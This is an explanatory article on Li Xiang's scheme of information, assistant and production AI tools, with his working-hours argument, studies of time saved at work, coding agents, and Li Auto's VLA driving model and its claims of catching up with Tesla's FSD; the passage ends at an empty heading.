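# Li Xiang's three levels of AI tools: information, assistant and production

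## Who Li Xiang is and what the three levels mean

In an interview in May 2025, the Chinese entrepreneur Li Xiang classified AI tools into three levels by how much of a job they take over from a person. An information tool (信息工具) returns answers and leaves the work to the person. An assistant tool (辅助工具) helps with a task that a person still carries out or oversees. A production tool (生产工具) does professional work in the person's place. Li Xiang holds that AI has real value only at the third level, and he has applied the idea mainly to driving.

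Li Xiang (李想) is the founder, chairman and chief executive of the carmaker Li Auto, according to its *2025 Interim Report* (2025). The company builds large family cars and had delivered 1,337,810 vehicles by the middle of 2025, according to the report's Chinese edition (Li Auto, 2025). In December 2024 Li Xiang announced that Li Auto was no longer just a car manufacturer but an AI company, as Wallstreetcn reported in *Li Xiang talks about "Li Auto's" latest strategy* (2024). The company's spending partly supports this claim. It spent 11.3 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, roughly half of it on AI, by the figures in Gasgoo's *AI and Embodied Intelligence Are Not a Diversion for Li Auto*. Rival carmakers have copied Li Auto's family cars feature by feature, as Chai Xuchen recounts in *车圈尽头是 AI，李想先一步到了路口*, and the company's chief technology officer, Xie Yan, told reporters in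 June 2026 that the way out of ruinous competition is to do what others find hard or impossible. Li Xiang therefore has a commercial interest in how people rank AI tools, because a ranking with autonomous work at the top also puts Li Auto's own project there.

### The interview of May 2025

Li Xiang set out the three levels on 7 May 2025, in the second "AI Talk", an interview format that Li Auto had started the previous December. In the first, he spoke to Zhang Xiaojun, a technology writer at Tencent News, after nine months out of public view, and described AI as "the whole of the future", according to Sina's *李想不想造车了* (2026). At the time, he wanted Li Auto's large language model to rank among the best three in China and promised to pay for whatever computing power that took, according to Sina's *李想:未来百分百会做人形机器人，但先要解决L4自动驾驶* (2026). By May he had a more specific project to explain, the VLA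 driver model. This new Li Auto driving system takes in camera images and language and outputs driving actions.

Li Xiang gave the interview at an awkward time to promote smart driving. A fatal crash of a Xiaomi car in late March had set off a public argument about the technology, and in April China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to stop exaggerating in their marketing and to make drivers fully aware of the systems' capabilities and limits. Li Fusheng (2025) describes this background in the China Daily report *Long road to go until AI passes its driving test*. Asked whether smart driving was nearing a plateau, Li Xiang replied that this was "the darkest hour before the dawn". He said Li Auto had tripled its planned budget for training infrastructure that year.

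Much of the conversation was about what a carmaker has to build itself. Li Xiang compared the freely available language models of the Chinese company DeepSeek to Linux, the open operating system, and said that Li Auto wanted to build "the Android of smart driving" on top of such a base. He said the company could use an outside model for language but had to build the parts that see and act itself, because nobody else would collect three-dimensional driving data for a carmaker or fit the software to the chips in its vehicles. He also announced that Li Auto would open the source code of Li OS, an operating system it had spent four years developing, partly in return for what it had gained from DeepSeek. He described agents in the car that would learn how a particular household talks and behaves.

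Li Xiang brought up the three levels while arguing for continued investment in a technology that the public had begun to distrust. They suited his argument because he could concede that existing AI fell short and still argue that the answer was to develop it to a higher level.

### The definitions

Li Fusheng sums up the scheme by saying that people first use AI to look things up, as they would use a search engine, then as an assistant, and in the end it takes over productive work from them. This summary leaves the borders between the levels undefined, but we can draw them reasonably well by asking who does the work and whether it can get done without a person taking part.

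With an **information tool**, the person does all the work. Li Xiang's example is the search engine. It returns an answer, and the person must judge whether the answer is right, decide what to do about it and do it. The division of labour is the same with a chatbot, though its answer may be longer and better organised than a page of search results. Li Xiang put most AI applications of the time at this level. His low opinion of it may come partly from a view he gave in the earlier talk. In the English version that Alibaba published, he said the internet gave people equal access to information, while AI was starting to do the same for knowledge and capability. By that reasoning, a tool that only provides information adds little to what the web already offered.

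An **assistant tool** does part of the task. Its output is a piece of the finished work, such as a draft, a completed form or a turn of the steering wheel, rather than just material for it. The person must stay to do the rest or to watch and correct, or else the work stops or goes wrong. Driver assistance is the obvious example from Li Xiang's industry. The link is clearer in Chinese, where the terms for this level and for "assisted driving" (辅助驾驶) both begin with 辅助.

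A **production tool** finishes the job without human involvement. Li Xiang's benchmark was "whether an AI agent can replace a human in a high-intensity, professional task". By this standard, the result has to be as good as a professional's, since otherwise somebody has to redo the work.

The third term, 生产工具, can mislead in both Chinese and English. Li Xiang uses it to mean something closer to a hired worker than to a tool. In ordinary Chinese, it means an instrument of production, such as a plough or a lathe. A worker has to operate those, so by Li Xiang's test a lathe would rank no higher than an assistant. The English term "productivity tool" is no closer to his meaning. It usually refers to office software such as a spreadsheet, which makes an accountant much faster but doesn't do the job without one.

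The levels describe uses of AI more than products. The same language model can serve at any level, depending on what the user hands over to it and how far the user can trust the result. The three kinds of tool can also exist side by side, although Li Fusheng calls the scheme a "three-stage framework" for the adoption of AI, and Li Xiang presented the production tool as something still to come.

### A family trip at each level

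Suppose two parents in Beijing want to take their children to the coast for a long weekend. They need train tickets, a hotel and something to do if it rains.

| Step | Information tool | Assistant tool | Production tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding trains, hotels and outings | AI lists options; a parent checks them | AI searches and compares; a parent looks over the shortlist | AI |
| Choosing within the budget | Parent | AI proposes a plan; a parent changes it and decides | AI, within limits that the parents gave at the start |
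| Booking and paying | Parent | AI fills in the forms; a parent checks the dates and confirms | AI |
| Coping when the railway cancels a train | A parent notices and starts again | AI sends a warning and suggests another train; a parent approves | AI rebooks, tells the hotel about the later arrival and informs the parents |

The first level saves the parents some reading. The second saves them a lot of typing and comparing, but one of them still spends the evening at the screen because they are responsible for catching a wrong date in a form. Both parents can do something else only at the third level.

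The border between the second and third levels is harder to draw than it looks in the table. A more sensible test than whether a person takes part is whether that person only approves the result or has to look for mistakes in it. Read literally, a system that arranges everything but asks for a single yes before it pays is an assistant tool, because a person has taken part. But a human travel agent asks for the same yes, and nobody would say that the client had done the agent's work. If the parents can approve the system's bookings as casually as they would a good travel agent's, the system has replaced the agent. Even a system that carries out every step alone hasn't done so if they have to open every booking because one in ten is wrong.

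Li Xiang's benchmark uses the word "professional", so holiday-planning software should be compared with the travel agent a family might otherwise have hired. Most families plan their own holidays without pay, and software that spares them the trouble is useful but doesn't replace anybody's job.

### AI agents, AGI and the grades of driving automation

Li Xiang framed his benchmark in terms of an AI agent, an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions to finish a task. GeekPark's *AI Agent, Destined to Explode?!* (2025), a discussion among technology journalists and the chief scientist of an AI company, lists three core abilities: perceiving, planning and acting. An agent arranging the family trip would read the timetables, break the trip down into bookings and then make them. The participants also distinguished "compiled" agents, such as those people build with the software Dify,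 from "interpreted" ones such as Manus. The terms come from programming. Roughly, a developer sets the steps for a compiled agent in advance, while an interpreted agent works out each step as it goes.

Li Auto's staff use the word "agent" in much the same way. In June 2026, Zhan Kun, who leads the company's work on base models, listed memory, planning, reasoning and execution as the marks of an agent. Chai compares an agent's work to driving, because planning a user's day out and planning a route both consist of understanding what the user wants, splitting up the task and carrying it out. This similarity explains why a carmaker's chief executive talks about agents. "Agent" describes how a system works, by taking one action after another towards a goal, and an agent that needs somebody to watch over it is still an assistant tool in Li Xiang's sense, not a production tool.

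AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Definitions vary, mainly over how many kinds of task the system must handle and how well. A production tool is a narrower idea, because it only has to do one job. A system that could drive as well as a professional driver but do nothing else would be a production tool, though far from AGI. Li Xiang uses the term AGI freely. On 27 March 2025, six weeks before the interview, he told the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing that the car industry was about to enter the age of AGI and that the car would change from a means of transport into an AI terminal, as Chen and Lü (2026) report in *理想汽车董事长李想:汽车产业将迎来通用人工智能时代*.

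For driving there is an established scale, which the engineering association SAE International maintains. Three of its grades matter for Li Xiang's argument, and what separates them is the part that the human has to play:

- **L2:** The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and step in at once when something goes wrong, with or without a warning.
- **L3:** The car drives itself under set conditions, for instance in slow motorway traffic. The driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the system requests it.
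- **L4:** Within its set conditions the car never needs a human to take over. If it cannot continue, it brings itself to a safe stop.

In December 2024, Li Xiang described L3 as supervised autonomous driving, Sina reports. This differs from the standard, which requires the driver to supervise constantly at L2 but not at L3.

### Other occasions

Li Xiang seems to have used these three terms only in the May 2025 interview. Reports of his other appearances contain the same general idea in different words, and "assistant" does not always mean the same thing. In December 2024 he divided AGI into three stages and called the second "becoming my assistant" (成为我的助手). That assistant finishes tasks by itself, so it corresponds to the production tool of May 2025, not the assistant tool.

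He has since proposed other schemes. In 2026 he split the development of autonomous driving into three periods, beginning with L2 driver assistance from 2018 to 2023, according to Gasgoo's *From Building Cars to 'Building Humans'*. In the same article he defines embodied intelligence, or AI with a physical body, as any machine whose sensors, models and processors let it work autonomously. At a company event on 15 June 2026 he described Li Auto's idea of a car as an electric car, a professional driver, an AI computer and a life assistant in one, as Wang (2026) reports in *电动车+职业司机+AI计算机+生活助手，才是李想的具身智能汽车*. That list doesn't include "production tool", but the professional driver is very close to what he had meant by the term, because the car does a job that people do for a living.

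## Chatbots, AI agents and the test of shorter working hours

Li Xiang complained that most AI applications of May 2025 returned search-style results or superficial answers drawn from very large datasets, as Li Fusheng reports. The complaint was harsh even then, because people were already using chatbots to draft documents and write code. A chatbot used this way is an assistant tool by Li Xiang's own definitions.

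For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers from 19 May 2025, twelve days after the interview. Just over half had used generative AI for their jobs. It saved them the most time on problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%), followed by preparing educational materials (9.8%). Li Xiang's placement was already out of date as a description of what people did with the best apps, though it is easier to defend as a count of products, since a great many apps may well have only answered questions.

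### The argument from working hours

Li Xiang offered his own working week as evidence. "AI is improving fast, but my working hours haven't shortened," he said, and he concluded that AI was not really saving people time or doing their jobs for them. He said the same evening that freeing people from overwork is what AI is for. Written out in full, with a premise that he left unspoken, the argument runs:

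1. AI is improving fast.
2. Li Xiang works as many hours as he did before.
3. If AI were doing people's work, they would work fewer hours. (He didn't say this, but the argument needs it.)
4. Therefore AI is not yet doing people's work.

Few people would dispute that AI was improving fast. Li's conclusion would follow without that premise, but the premise makes his unchanged working hours surprising. If rapid progress has not shortened his week, he can argue that AI needs to take over work and not just give better answers.

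Li Xiang's own hours are weak evidence, because he is only one person and, as a founder, he decides how much work to take on. In 2025, Li Auto's deliveries fell by 18.8% to 406,000 vehicles, and the company made an operating loss of 520 million yuan after two years of profit, according to Caixin Global's *Li Auto turns to AI after sales slump* (2026). A chief executive in that position would probably work long hours whatever his software could do.

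The weakest part of the argument is its unstated premise that working hours show whether AI has become a production tool. AI could take over much of somebody's work without shortening the week, if the person or the employer fills the free time with more work. Hours could also fall without any production tool, as when a spreadsheet lets an accountant go home early. So we can't infer a tool's level from working hours, though we can use them to judge whether AI is relieving people of overwork.

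### Where the saved time goes

Suh and Oh asked workers which tasks they did, how generative AI had changed the time each task took, and how much they now produced if their earlier output was 100. Those who had used AI in the previous week reported working 3.8% less on average. That is about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, which a busy executive could easily overlook. Roughly half the users had saved almost no time, a small group had saved more than 20%, and a few were taking longer to do their work.

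The workers who saved the most time did not produce noticeably more than the others. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008. Suh and Oh infer that people mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. That would explain how AI can reduce work without shortening the working day. According to Zhang Can's 2026 Caixin article *AI提效能否解放劳动者？*, young Americans who use AI pretend to be busy so that nobody gives them extra tasks. However, the Korean figures are the workers' own estimates, and everyone may have produced somewhat more, since the correlation only shows that those who saved more time did not raise their output more than those who saved less.

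Records of computer use show a similar pattern. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) followed workers whose employers had given them Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks spent over 3.5 hours less on email each week. The average saving among everyone offered it, including people who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours. The number of documents they wrote barely rose, and the study found no sign that they had taken on new responsibilities. It also cites Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that AI chatbots had no measurable effect on Danish workers' hours or earnings. That finding doesn't necessarily contradict the Korean survey, since people can save time and keep it for themselves at work without changing their recorded hours.

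Competition can also take away the time AI saves. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used diaries in which Americans recorded a day's activities in 15-minute intervals between 2004 and 2023. It compared occupations by how closely their tasks resembled the content of AI patents. After the release of ChatGPT, moving from an occupation a quarter of the way up this scale to one three-quarters of the way up was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. The increase was largest where workers had little bargaining power and where companies competed hard for customers. In such a market, rivals can buy the same software, so the gain goes to customers as lower prices or better products, and little is left for the staff. Li Auto sells cars in this kind of market, so its chief executive's unchanged hours are roughly what the study would predict even if AI were doing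 a lot of work there.

Their evidence is indirect. They measured how exposed an occupation was to AI, not whether a given worker used it, and the diaries end before AI agents were in common use. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), which uses more recent American data, found that AI's positive effect on hours worked weakened markedly after large language models arrived. These studies give no good reason to think that AI reliably lengthens the working week, but they do show that working hours can change independently of how much work AI does, which is enough to undermine Li Xiang's inference.

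### The coding agent as a hard case

By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is no longer fair to say that the leading products give "superficial answers", and many have clearly moved past the first level. It is less obvious whether they have reached the third. Coding agents are the best case to examine, because programming is a demanding profession and a programmer usually reviews the agent's code.

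Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a feature to a company's website. The agent reads the existing code, writes the change, runs the tests and fixes whatever fails. The programmer then reads the result and decides whether it goes live. As with the travel agent's bookings, this approval alone doesn't make the agent an assistant tool. Many software companies also have a colleague review code that humans write, so the classification depends on whether the agent's code needs more checking than a competent colleague's would.

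That varies with the task. If the tests are thorough and the change is easy to undo, the programmer can skim the result and approve it, and the agent has done a professional's work. In a payment system, where the tests could miss a subtle error that costs a lot of money, the programmer may have to reconstruct the reasoning behind every line. This can take as long as writing the code, in which case the agent has only assisted.

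Wu Xue (2026), in Xinmin Weekly's *AI智能体浪潮下，“一人公司”能走多远？*, puts the share of code written by AI at about 90% at the AI company Anthropic. Such figures don't show whether AI shortens working hours, because they don't measure how much work people put into instructing the agents and checking their output.

Coding agents also show why working hours can be a misleading test. A programmer who used to complete five day-long tasks in a 40-hour week might now spend two hours per task instructing agents and reviewing their work, so the same workload would take only ten hours. If the employer then asks for twenty tasks, the programmer is back at 40 hours and produces four times as much. The working-hours test would show no benefit from AI, even though agents now do the programming and the programmer supervises them.

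Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) report on an eight-month study of an American technology company, from April to December 2025, in which AI tools made productivity surge but also brought mental fatigue and unsustainable hours. In a passage quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post of the same title, they describe employees who wrote code by hand while AI generated another version, ran several agents in parallel, and revived tasks they had long put off because AI could "handle them" in the background. Much of the extra work was therefore work they had previously decided not to do. In *Why Hasn’t AI Made Work Easier?*, the writer Cal Newport accepts that single tasks seem to go faster but doubts that people are speeding up the right parts of their jobs, since many of the memos and slides they produce are too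 sloppy to be useful. If he is right, busyness among AI users is a sign of poor output as well as extra output.

The AI scientist Yang Guangyu takes this way of working further than most. Yang told interviewers about a period of working at three desks pushed together, with nine screens full of agents, when at every moment some agent had stopped and was waiting for instructions. Kuaidao Qingyi (2026), in *AI越强，我们为什么反而越忙？*, recounts this as an example of AI making people busier. How the agents fit Li Xiang's levels depends on why they had stopped. An agent that halts mid-task because it needs guidance is an assistant tool. If it has finished and needs a new task, it is like a contractor waiting for the next commission, and the wait does not rule it out as a production tool.

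The same essay describes Every, a company of just over thirty people that had automated whatever it could with the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. It had cut no jobs and had more work than before. Dan Shipper, a co-founder, explains that AI makes yesterday's skills cheap. According to Kuaidao Qingyi, human judgement and attention then become scarce. Every's staff are unusually skilled with AI and many of them write about it publicly, so an ordinary office might fare differently. Still, at a company like Every, AI could meet Li Xiang's benchmark on one task after another without shortening anyone's working week.

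### Li Xiang on agents and one-person companies

Li Xiang has shifted his emphasis towards agents. On 26 January 2026 he called an all-staff meeting without notice and spoke for most of two hours about where AI was going. He said 2026 was the last chance for any company hoping to reach the top tier in AI. Gasgoo's *Li Auto Uses Two Hours, Chasing AI's "Last Bus"* recounts that many employees wrote on the company's internal network that they had not understood the talk or doubted its point. Gasgoo also reported that his plans included general-purpose agents that work across a whole system. By February he was saying that AI was evolving from chatbots to agents and that cars should serve people without waiting to be asked (Internet Info Agency, 2026). This in effect revises his placement of May 2025, though he doesn't seem to have presented it as a revision.

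He returned to the subject in a post to his WeChat contacts, which Sina's *李想:AI Agent使用效果差距超10倍，会用工具者效率碾压* (2026) reports under the date of 27 February. The report doesn't state the year, but 2026 fits best with his other remarks on agents. He wrote that people get very different results from agents. Some treat them as an "advanced toy" for simple questions and answers, while skilled users reorganise their whole way of working, make decisions faster or even develop new business. The headline puts the gap at more than tenfold, but the report gives no evidence for that figure.

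The post fits both the reading of the three levels as uses of AI and the wide differences between users in the Korean survey. But Li Xiang added that tools will not replace people, only speed up the elimination of those who can't use advanced ones, and that the key skill at work will be designing and directing agents. In May 2025 his benchmark had been replacing a person in a professional task. The two statements are compatible if "replace" meant taking over tasks in May 2025 and removing people from the workforce in the later statement. On that reading, a person is still in charge of a production tool and may be as busy as before.

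Li went further in a May 2026 interview with the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao, saying that ordinary users can improve their skills with AI but only professionals can use it to the full, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto Will Not Initiate Layoffs* (2026). In the Korean survey, however, workers with twenty years' less experience saved about two percentage points more of their time. The survey measured average savings in mid-2025, mostly before people had agents to direct. A professional may still get the most out of an agent on difficult work, because a beginner can't easily tell whether its code is good.

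In the same interview Li Xiang rejected the "one-person company", a business in which a single founder runs everything with AI agents. The idea was fashionable by then. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted a one-person company worth more than a billion dollars, and Shenzhen had a 2026–2027 plan to support such firms and had named its first ten communities for them. Li Xiang said he had believed that AI could help one person run a firm, but had found through testing that he was wrong. He said that people who claimed to have shown it worked often did little more than post updates about it, and had not built a working production environment, which was hard to do.

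In software, a production environment is the live system that real customers depend on, not a demonstration or a test. To work in one, an agent needs access to the company's data and accounts, permission to act on them, and some way to catch and undo its mistakes. In the family trip example, an agent that plans the trip perfectly but can't pay for the train tickets can't do a travel agent's job. In May 2025 Li Xiang blamed AI itself for falling short. A year later he described an obstacle that a better model would only partly remove, because someone still has to set up the access, permissions and error handling it needs.

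Gasgoo gives no details of how he tested the idea, so it is hard to say how much his result proves. A one-person company is also a much tougher test than the one he set in 2025, because agents have to handle sales, accounts, legal work and customer service all at once. Agents could therefore be able to replace a programmer but not to run a company.

The American telemedicine start-up Medvi came close to the ideal, with two employees, more than ten AI tools and reported annual revenue of $400 million. Huanqiu's *AI工具不断降低创业门槛,“一人公司”成创业新热点* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company faced accusations of false marketing, warnings from regulators and lawsuits. Its revenue suggests that a tiny staff can produce a great deal with AI, but doesn't show that the work met a professional standard.

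Li Xiang also promised Luo that Li Auto would not initiate layoffs, and advised other companies to think twice before cutting staff. He expected some employees to choose to leave as AI spread through the company, because they doubted their abilities or had lost faith in the firm. A chief executive who adopts AI and keeps the staff presumably wants more or better work from them, a possibility Li's argument from working hours had left out.

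## Driver assistance and Li Auto's driving model

Li Auto is trying to automate the profession of driving. In the company's account of the May 2025 interview, Li Xiang cited existing driver assistance as an example of an assistant tool. The company expected its VLA driver model to become a professional production tool for transport. It was therefore selling cars at the second level, assistant, while promising software that would raise them to the third, production.

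Li Xiang still ranked ordinary smart cars this way a year later. Phoenix Tech's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化* (2026) reports his remarks at Livis Day, a Li Auto software event on 15 June 2026. He said that human and machine share the driving in such cars, whereas real embodied intelligence has to complete tasks on its own.

His levels fit the standard grades of driving automation fairly well. An L2 system is an assistant tool, and an L4 car is a production tool within its permitted area. L3 is harder to place. The person in the cab of an L3 lorry could do other work in a traffic jam, but the haulage company would still have to pay somebody to sit there, so L3 falls short of Li Xiang's benchmark for a production tool.

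Production tools for driving already existed in May 2025, so Li Xiang's "not yet" was right about the cars Li Auto was selling but not about driving in general. Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China were carrying taxi passengers with nobody at the wheel, though only in areas the companies had chosen. Li Auto's goal was harder in one respect, because it wanted to build a car that a family could own and take almost anywhere.

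### Insects, mammals and humans

Li Xiang described the technology as an evolution. He compared rule-based driving systems to insects, end-to-end models to mammals and the VLA driver model to humans.

In a rule-based system, engineers write instructions for each kind of situation, such as how much room to leave when passing a parked van, and the car uses a detailed map to locate the lanes. Like an insect, it responds to a given stimulus in a fixed way. If road workers have moved the lanes since the map was last updated, the car has little else to rely on.

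An end-to-end model replaces most of these rules with a neural network that turns sensor data into a path for the car. It learns from recordings of human drivers, so it can pick up habits that are hard to write down, like edging into traffic. But it copies the drivers' actions without their reasoning, and it may fail in situations that are rare in the recordings. Li Auto therefore added a second model that could interpret images in words. NVIDIA's *VLA* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Li Auto's head of autonomous driving research, calls the pair a mixture of fast and slow thinking and reports that more than 400,000 cars use it.

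The VLA driver model combines two earlier models into one and selects when to use slower reasoning. Suppose a car approaches a bus lane with a sign giving the hours when other traffic may use it. The model has to detect the lane, read the sign, compare the hours with the current time and steer accordingly. In the older design, one model would read the sign and send a recommendation to another that steered. Because a single model now does both, engineers can train the reading and the steering together. The same model also handles spoken requests from passengers, such as pulling over after the junction.

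The comparison with animals ranks designs, and a system with a "human" design can still drive badly. Li Xiang himself gave a reason for caution in March 2026, when his colleague Zhan Kun presented the next version, MindVLA-o1. He wrote that all existing end-to-end systems learn to drive from flat video, like somebody who watches 100,000 hours of dashcam footage at a computer and then takes to the road. Huanqiu reported that he thought these systems were far from human intelligence. The new model would work in three dimensions from the start, identifying an object and its location in one step, and would predict the next few seconds before acting.

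His criticism seems to apply to the VLA driver model too, since that model also turns sensor data into driving actions within one network. If so, by his own account, the system he had placed at the human stage in May 2025 was well short of that stage ten months later.

### How Li Auto trains the model

Li Auto divides the training into three parts and compares them to the way a person learns to drive. Pre-training uses images and text to give the model general knowledge of the physical world and traffic. Post-training is like driving school, where the model learns from examples of driving to connect what it sees with what a driver does. Reinforcement learning is like practice on the road, where the model takes an action, receives a score and adjusts.

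Much of this practice takes place in simulation. Li Auto's *2025 中期報告*, the Chinese edition of its interim report, describes the "world model" the company built, which is software that produces artificial traffic scenes by reconstructing real ones and generating new ones. The simulation is "closed-loop", which means the car's actions change what happens next. If the driving model brakes too late, the car gets dangerously close to the van in front. The model can't learn the effects of its actions from a recording, because the other vehicles do the same thing whatever it decides.

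The model receives feedback on safety, efficiency and comfort, according to Li Auto's *2025 Annual Report*. These aims can conflict, since a car that waits for a very large gap at every junction is safe but slow. How boldly the model drives therefore depends on how engineers weight the three. For the 2026 version, the company increased the scale of imitation learning by 50% and that of reinforcement learning fifteenfold, Phoenix Tech reports. The greater increase in reinforcement learning fits the company's aim of replacing professional drivers, because a model that only imitates people will struggle to drive better than they do.

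Li Auto also aims for what it calls "superalignment", meaning that its driving model should obey traffic rules and share the habits and values of a considerate human driver. This is more modest than the word's usual meaning in AI research, which is keeping AI systems under control when they are much more capable than people. Recordings of human driving include many people cutting in, and a more capable model could learn to do that more skilfully. Superalignment is a sensible addition to Li Xiang's benchmark, because a family would not keep a skilled chauffeur whose driving frightened them.

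### Release and use in 2025

Li Auto released the VLA driver model in August 2025 and extended it in September to all cars with AD Max, its more advanced driver assistance package. By 21 November, owners had driven more than 312 million kilometres with it, according to 42HOW's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?*. Gasgoo puts the model's monthly usage rate at 80% by the end of the year. The annual report gives an "engagement rate" of 99.5% for the company's driver assistance as a whole.

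Figures like these show that owners find the system useful, or at least worth trying, but not that it can replace a driver. One owner might commute without ever touching the wheel, while another grabs it every few minutes to avoid a cyclist. Both probably count as users for the month, but only the first has a car that might manage without a driver. Even for that car, a month without an accident proves little, because human drivers rarely have serious accidents either.

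The distances are also less impressive than the percentages. Li Auto's cars covered 3.07 billion kilometres with driver assistance in 2025. That is about 2,300 kilometres for each of the 1.34 million cars it had delivered by the middle of the year. A full-time taxi driver could cover that distance in a couple of weeks. The average would be higher without the cars that lacked the system or had gone out of use. But even if nearly everyone uses a feature, they may still do much of their driving without it.

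Better tests of Li Xiang's claim would be how far the car travels before a driver has to intervene for safety, and how often it crashes compared with human drivers on similar roads. Li Auto does not appear to have published either figure for the VLA driver model alongside its usage figures. It reports instead that its active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had helped users avoid more than 12 million potential accidents by the end of 2025. With 1.54 million cars delivered, that would be almost eight accidents per car, far more than their drivers could plausibly have had, so the count must include many incidents that would have ended harmlessly anyway. 42HOW also gives a narrower count of over 14,000 "extreme incidents" avoided by 20 November, or roughly one for every 110 cars, which is easier to believe. But emergency braking also protects people who are driving themselves,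 so avoided accidents are evidence of good driver assistance but don't show that the car can drive without a person.

Li Auto's wording is cautious in places. Its annual report describes the VLA driver model as "like a personal driver" and, in the same sentence, as providing an "assisted driving experience". The comparison is loose, because assisted driving requires supervision that a personal driver would not need.

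A car that is an assistant tool on the motorway can come close to being a production tool for some smaller tasks. In November 2025, Li Auto introduced a function that lets a car drive into one of the company's charging stations, find a free bay, park, leave after charging and pay. If the function works reliably, it completes the whole errand, but only at low speed and on sites that Li Auto controls, where a cloud system directs the car to a bay and the bay's lock lowers as the car approaches.

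### Livis Day and the promise to match Tesla

In May 2026, Li Xiang dated the L3 period from 2023 to 2028 and the L4 period from 2028 to 2033, Gasgoo reports. If a driving system has to reach L4 to count as a production tool, Li Auto's cars won't have one before 2028 on his timetable.

At Livis Day a few weeks later, Li Xiang presented the car as, among other things, a "professional driver". The company promised a new version of its driving system, now called Mach VLA, in the third quarter of 2026, and said the system would match version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in the fourth. Zhan had spent two weeks trying FSD in Silicon Valley and concluded that no Chinese system was yet in the global first tier with it, according to Sanyan Keji's *理想高管称除特斯拉FSD外国内暂无智驾第一梯队* (2026).

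One technical claim at the event was that Mach VLA responds in 0.28 seconds and can shorten a car's stopping distance from 120 km/h by about six metres. That figure is right if the comparison is with an ordinary driver who reacts in 0.45 seconds, because a car at that speed travels just under six metres in the extra 0.17 seconds. Phoenix Tech's report also calls the system faster than a Formula 1 driver, but it gives the racing driver's reaction time as 0.25 seconds, which is faster than Mach VLA's. A quick reaction helps only if the system has identified what it should react to.

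The next day, Zhan and the chief technology officer, Xie Yan, explained what catching up with FSD would involve. According to the Chinese outlet Photon Planet (光子星球), the targets were a feeling of safety, efficiency and comfort, and specific skills such as reversing to let another car pass and judging very narrow gaps. Zhan was "very confident" because the company's new Mach M100 chip still had performance to spare. Some owners of the L9 Livis, the first model with that chip, had complained that the car accelerated sluggishly and was timid when other cars competed for space. Xie said the next version would be more assertive.

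Li Auto met the first deadline. On 10 September, Li Xiang announced that Mach VLA 2.0 was rolling out to AD Max cars already on the road, which have almost a million owners, according to Yicai's *马赫VLA 2.0开始陆续推送至已交付AD Max车型* (2026). DoNews reports that the update reached cars from as early as 2022, after several months of work to compress the driving model and adapt it to older chips. This achievement matters to Li Xiang's argument because a better driving model is of little use to families if only the newest cars can run it.

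*理想汽车推送OTA 8.7版本 智驾、座舱及电动体验多项升级* (Yan, 2026) reports that an update on 11 November let drivers choose between "standard" and "efficient" driving styles, made the cars slow down earlier in some situations and improved their handling of complicated or ambiguous spoken commands. These changes refine an assistant tool. But the update was for models up to 2025, so it is weak evidence about the newest cars, which have the best chance of matching Tesla. By 5 December, with almost four weeks of the quarter left, Li Auto did not seem to have announced that it had matched FSD V14.

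Doing so would not by itself give Li Auto a production tool. The version of FSD that Tesla sells to car owners requires supervision, and in China the company has renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Kuai Keji's *理想、小鹏辅助驾驶升级 直接对标特斯拉FSD V14* (2026). Analysts at CITIC Securities put FSD V14 close to L4, according to Yicai, so a system that matched it might do more than the word "assisted" suggests. But an owner who still has to watch the road gains comfort without gaining free time. Tesla's driverless taxis, which were running in eight American cities by early November, would be a better target for a company that wants to replace professional drivers.

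### Does AI distract Li Auto from making cars?

Critics say that Li Auto neglects its cars for AI and that its claims about AI go beyond what its products can do. Li Xiang answered the first complaint shortly before Livis Day. He wrote that people kept telling him carmakers should just build cars, and predicted that after the event they would see the company as "doubling down on our core business".

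The complaint had some basis. In the first quarter of 2026, Li Auto's revenue fell 11.4% and it made a net loss of 2.3 billion yuan, while its research spending rose. Several senior people had left since the middle of 2025, and Gasgoo reports that the departures affected the autonomous driving team most. Losing those engineers threatened the VLA driver model more directly than any lack of enthusiasm for it.

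Still, much of the AI spending goes into the cars. Sun (2026) reports in *理想汽车Q3毛利率环比回升、营收同比增长5.4%* that more than 210,000 M100 chips were in Li Auto vehicles by late November. Third-quarter deliveries rose 7.2% from a year earlier, and management expected to return to profit in the fourth quarter. The recovery owed a lot to new models, so it doesn't prove that buyers wanted the AI, but it does weaken the charge of neglect.

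The second complaint is more convincing. Gasgoo's *Li Xiang Talks AI, A Chasm Behind Him?* (2026) criticizes the "persuasion and self-justification" in how Li Xiang talks about AI, and finds the abilities shown at Livis Day unremarkable beside those of other carmakers. It also notes that Li Auto's shares fell by 1.5% and then 3.75% in the two days after the event, but share prices move that much for many reasons, and the same article quotes an owner who considers Li Auto's driving system "leagues ahead". The product's name is better evidence, because Li Auto has called its software a "driver" since 2025 even though the person behind the wheel still has to supervise it.

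Li Xiang can reply that he was describing where the technology was going, and his timetable for L4 supports that claim. But a buyer who hears "professional driver" at a product launch is less likely to think of that timetable.

Humanoid robots are harder to defend as part of the core business, but Li Auto gives them lower priority than its cars for now. Its president, Ma Donghui, said in November that driving, chips, batteries and motors had priority for research money and that the company was in no hurry to sell robots to consumers. It plans instead to put several hundred wheeled robots into factories in 2027 to do repetitive and physically demanding work. If they can work without supervision, Li Auto may have production tools on its assembly lines before it has one on the road.

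## AGI and responsibility for the result

Li Xiang linked autonomous work to responsibility months before he set out the three levels. In the first AI Talk, on 25 December 2024, Zhang Xiaojun asked him how AI products would change as the technology improved. He described three stages on the way to AGI, with responsibility for the result passing from the person to the AI between the first stage and the second.

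### The three stages of December 2024

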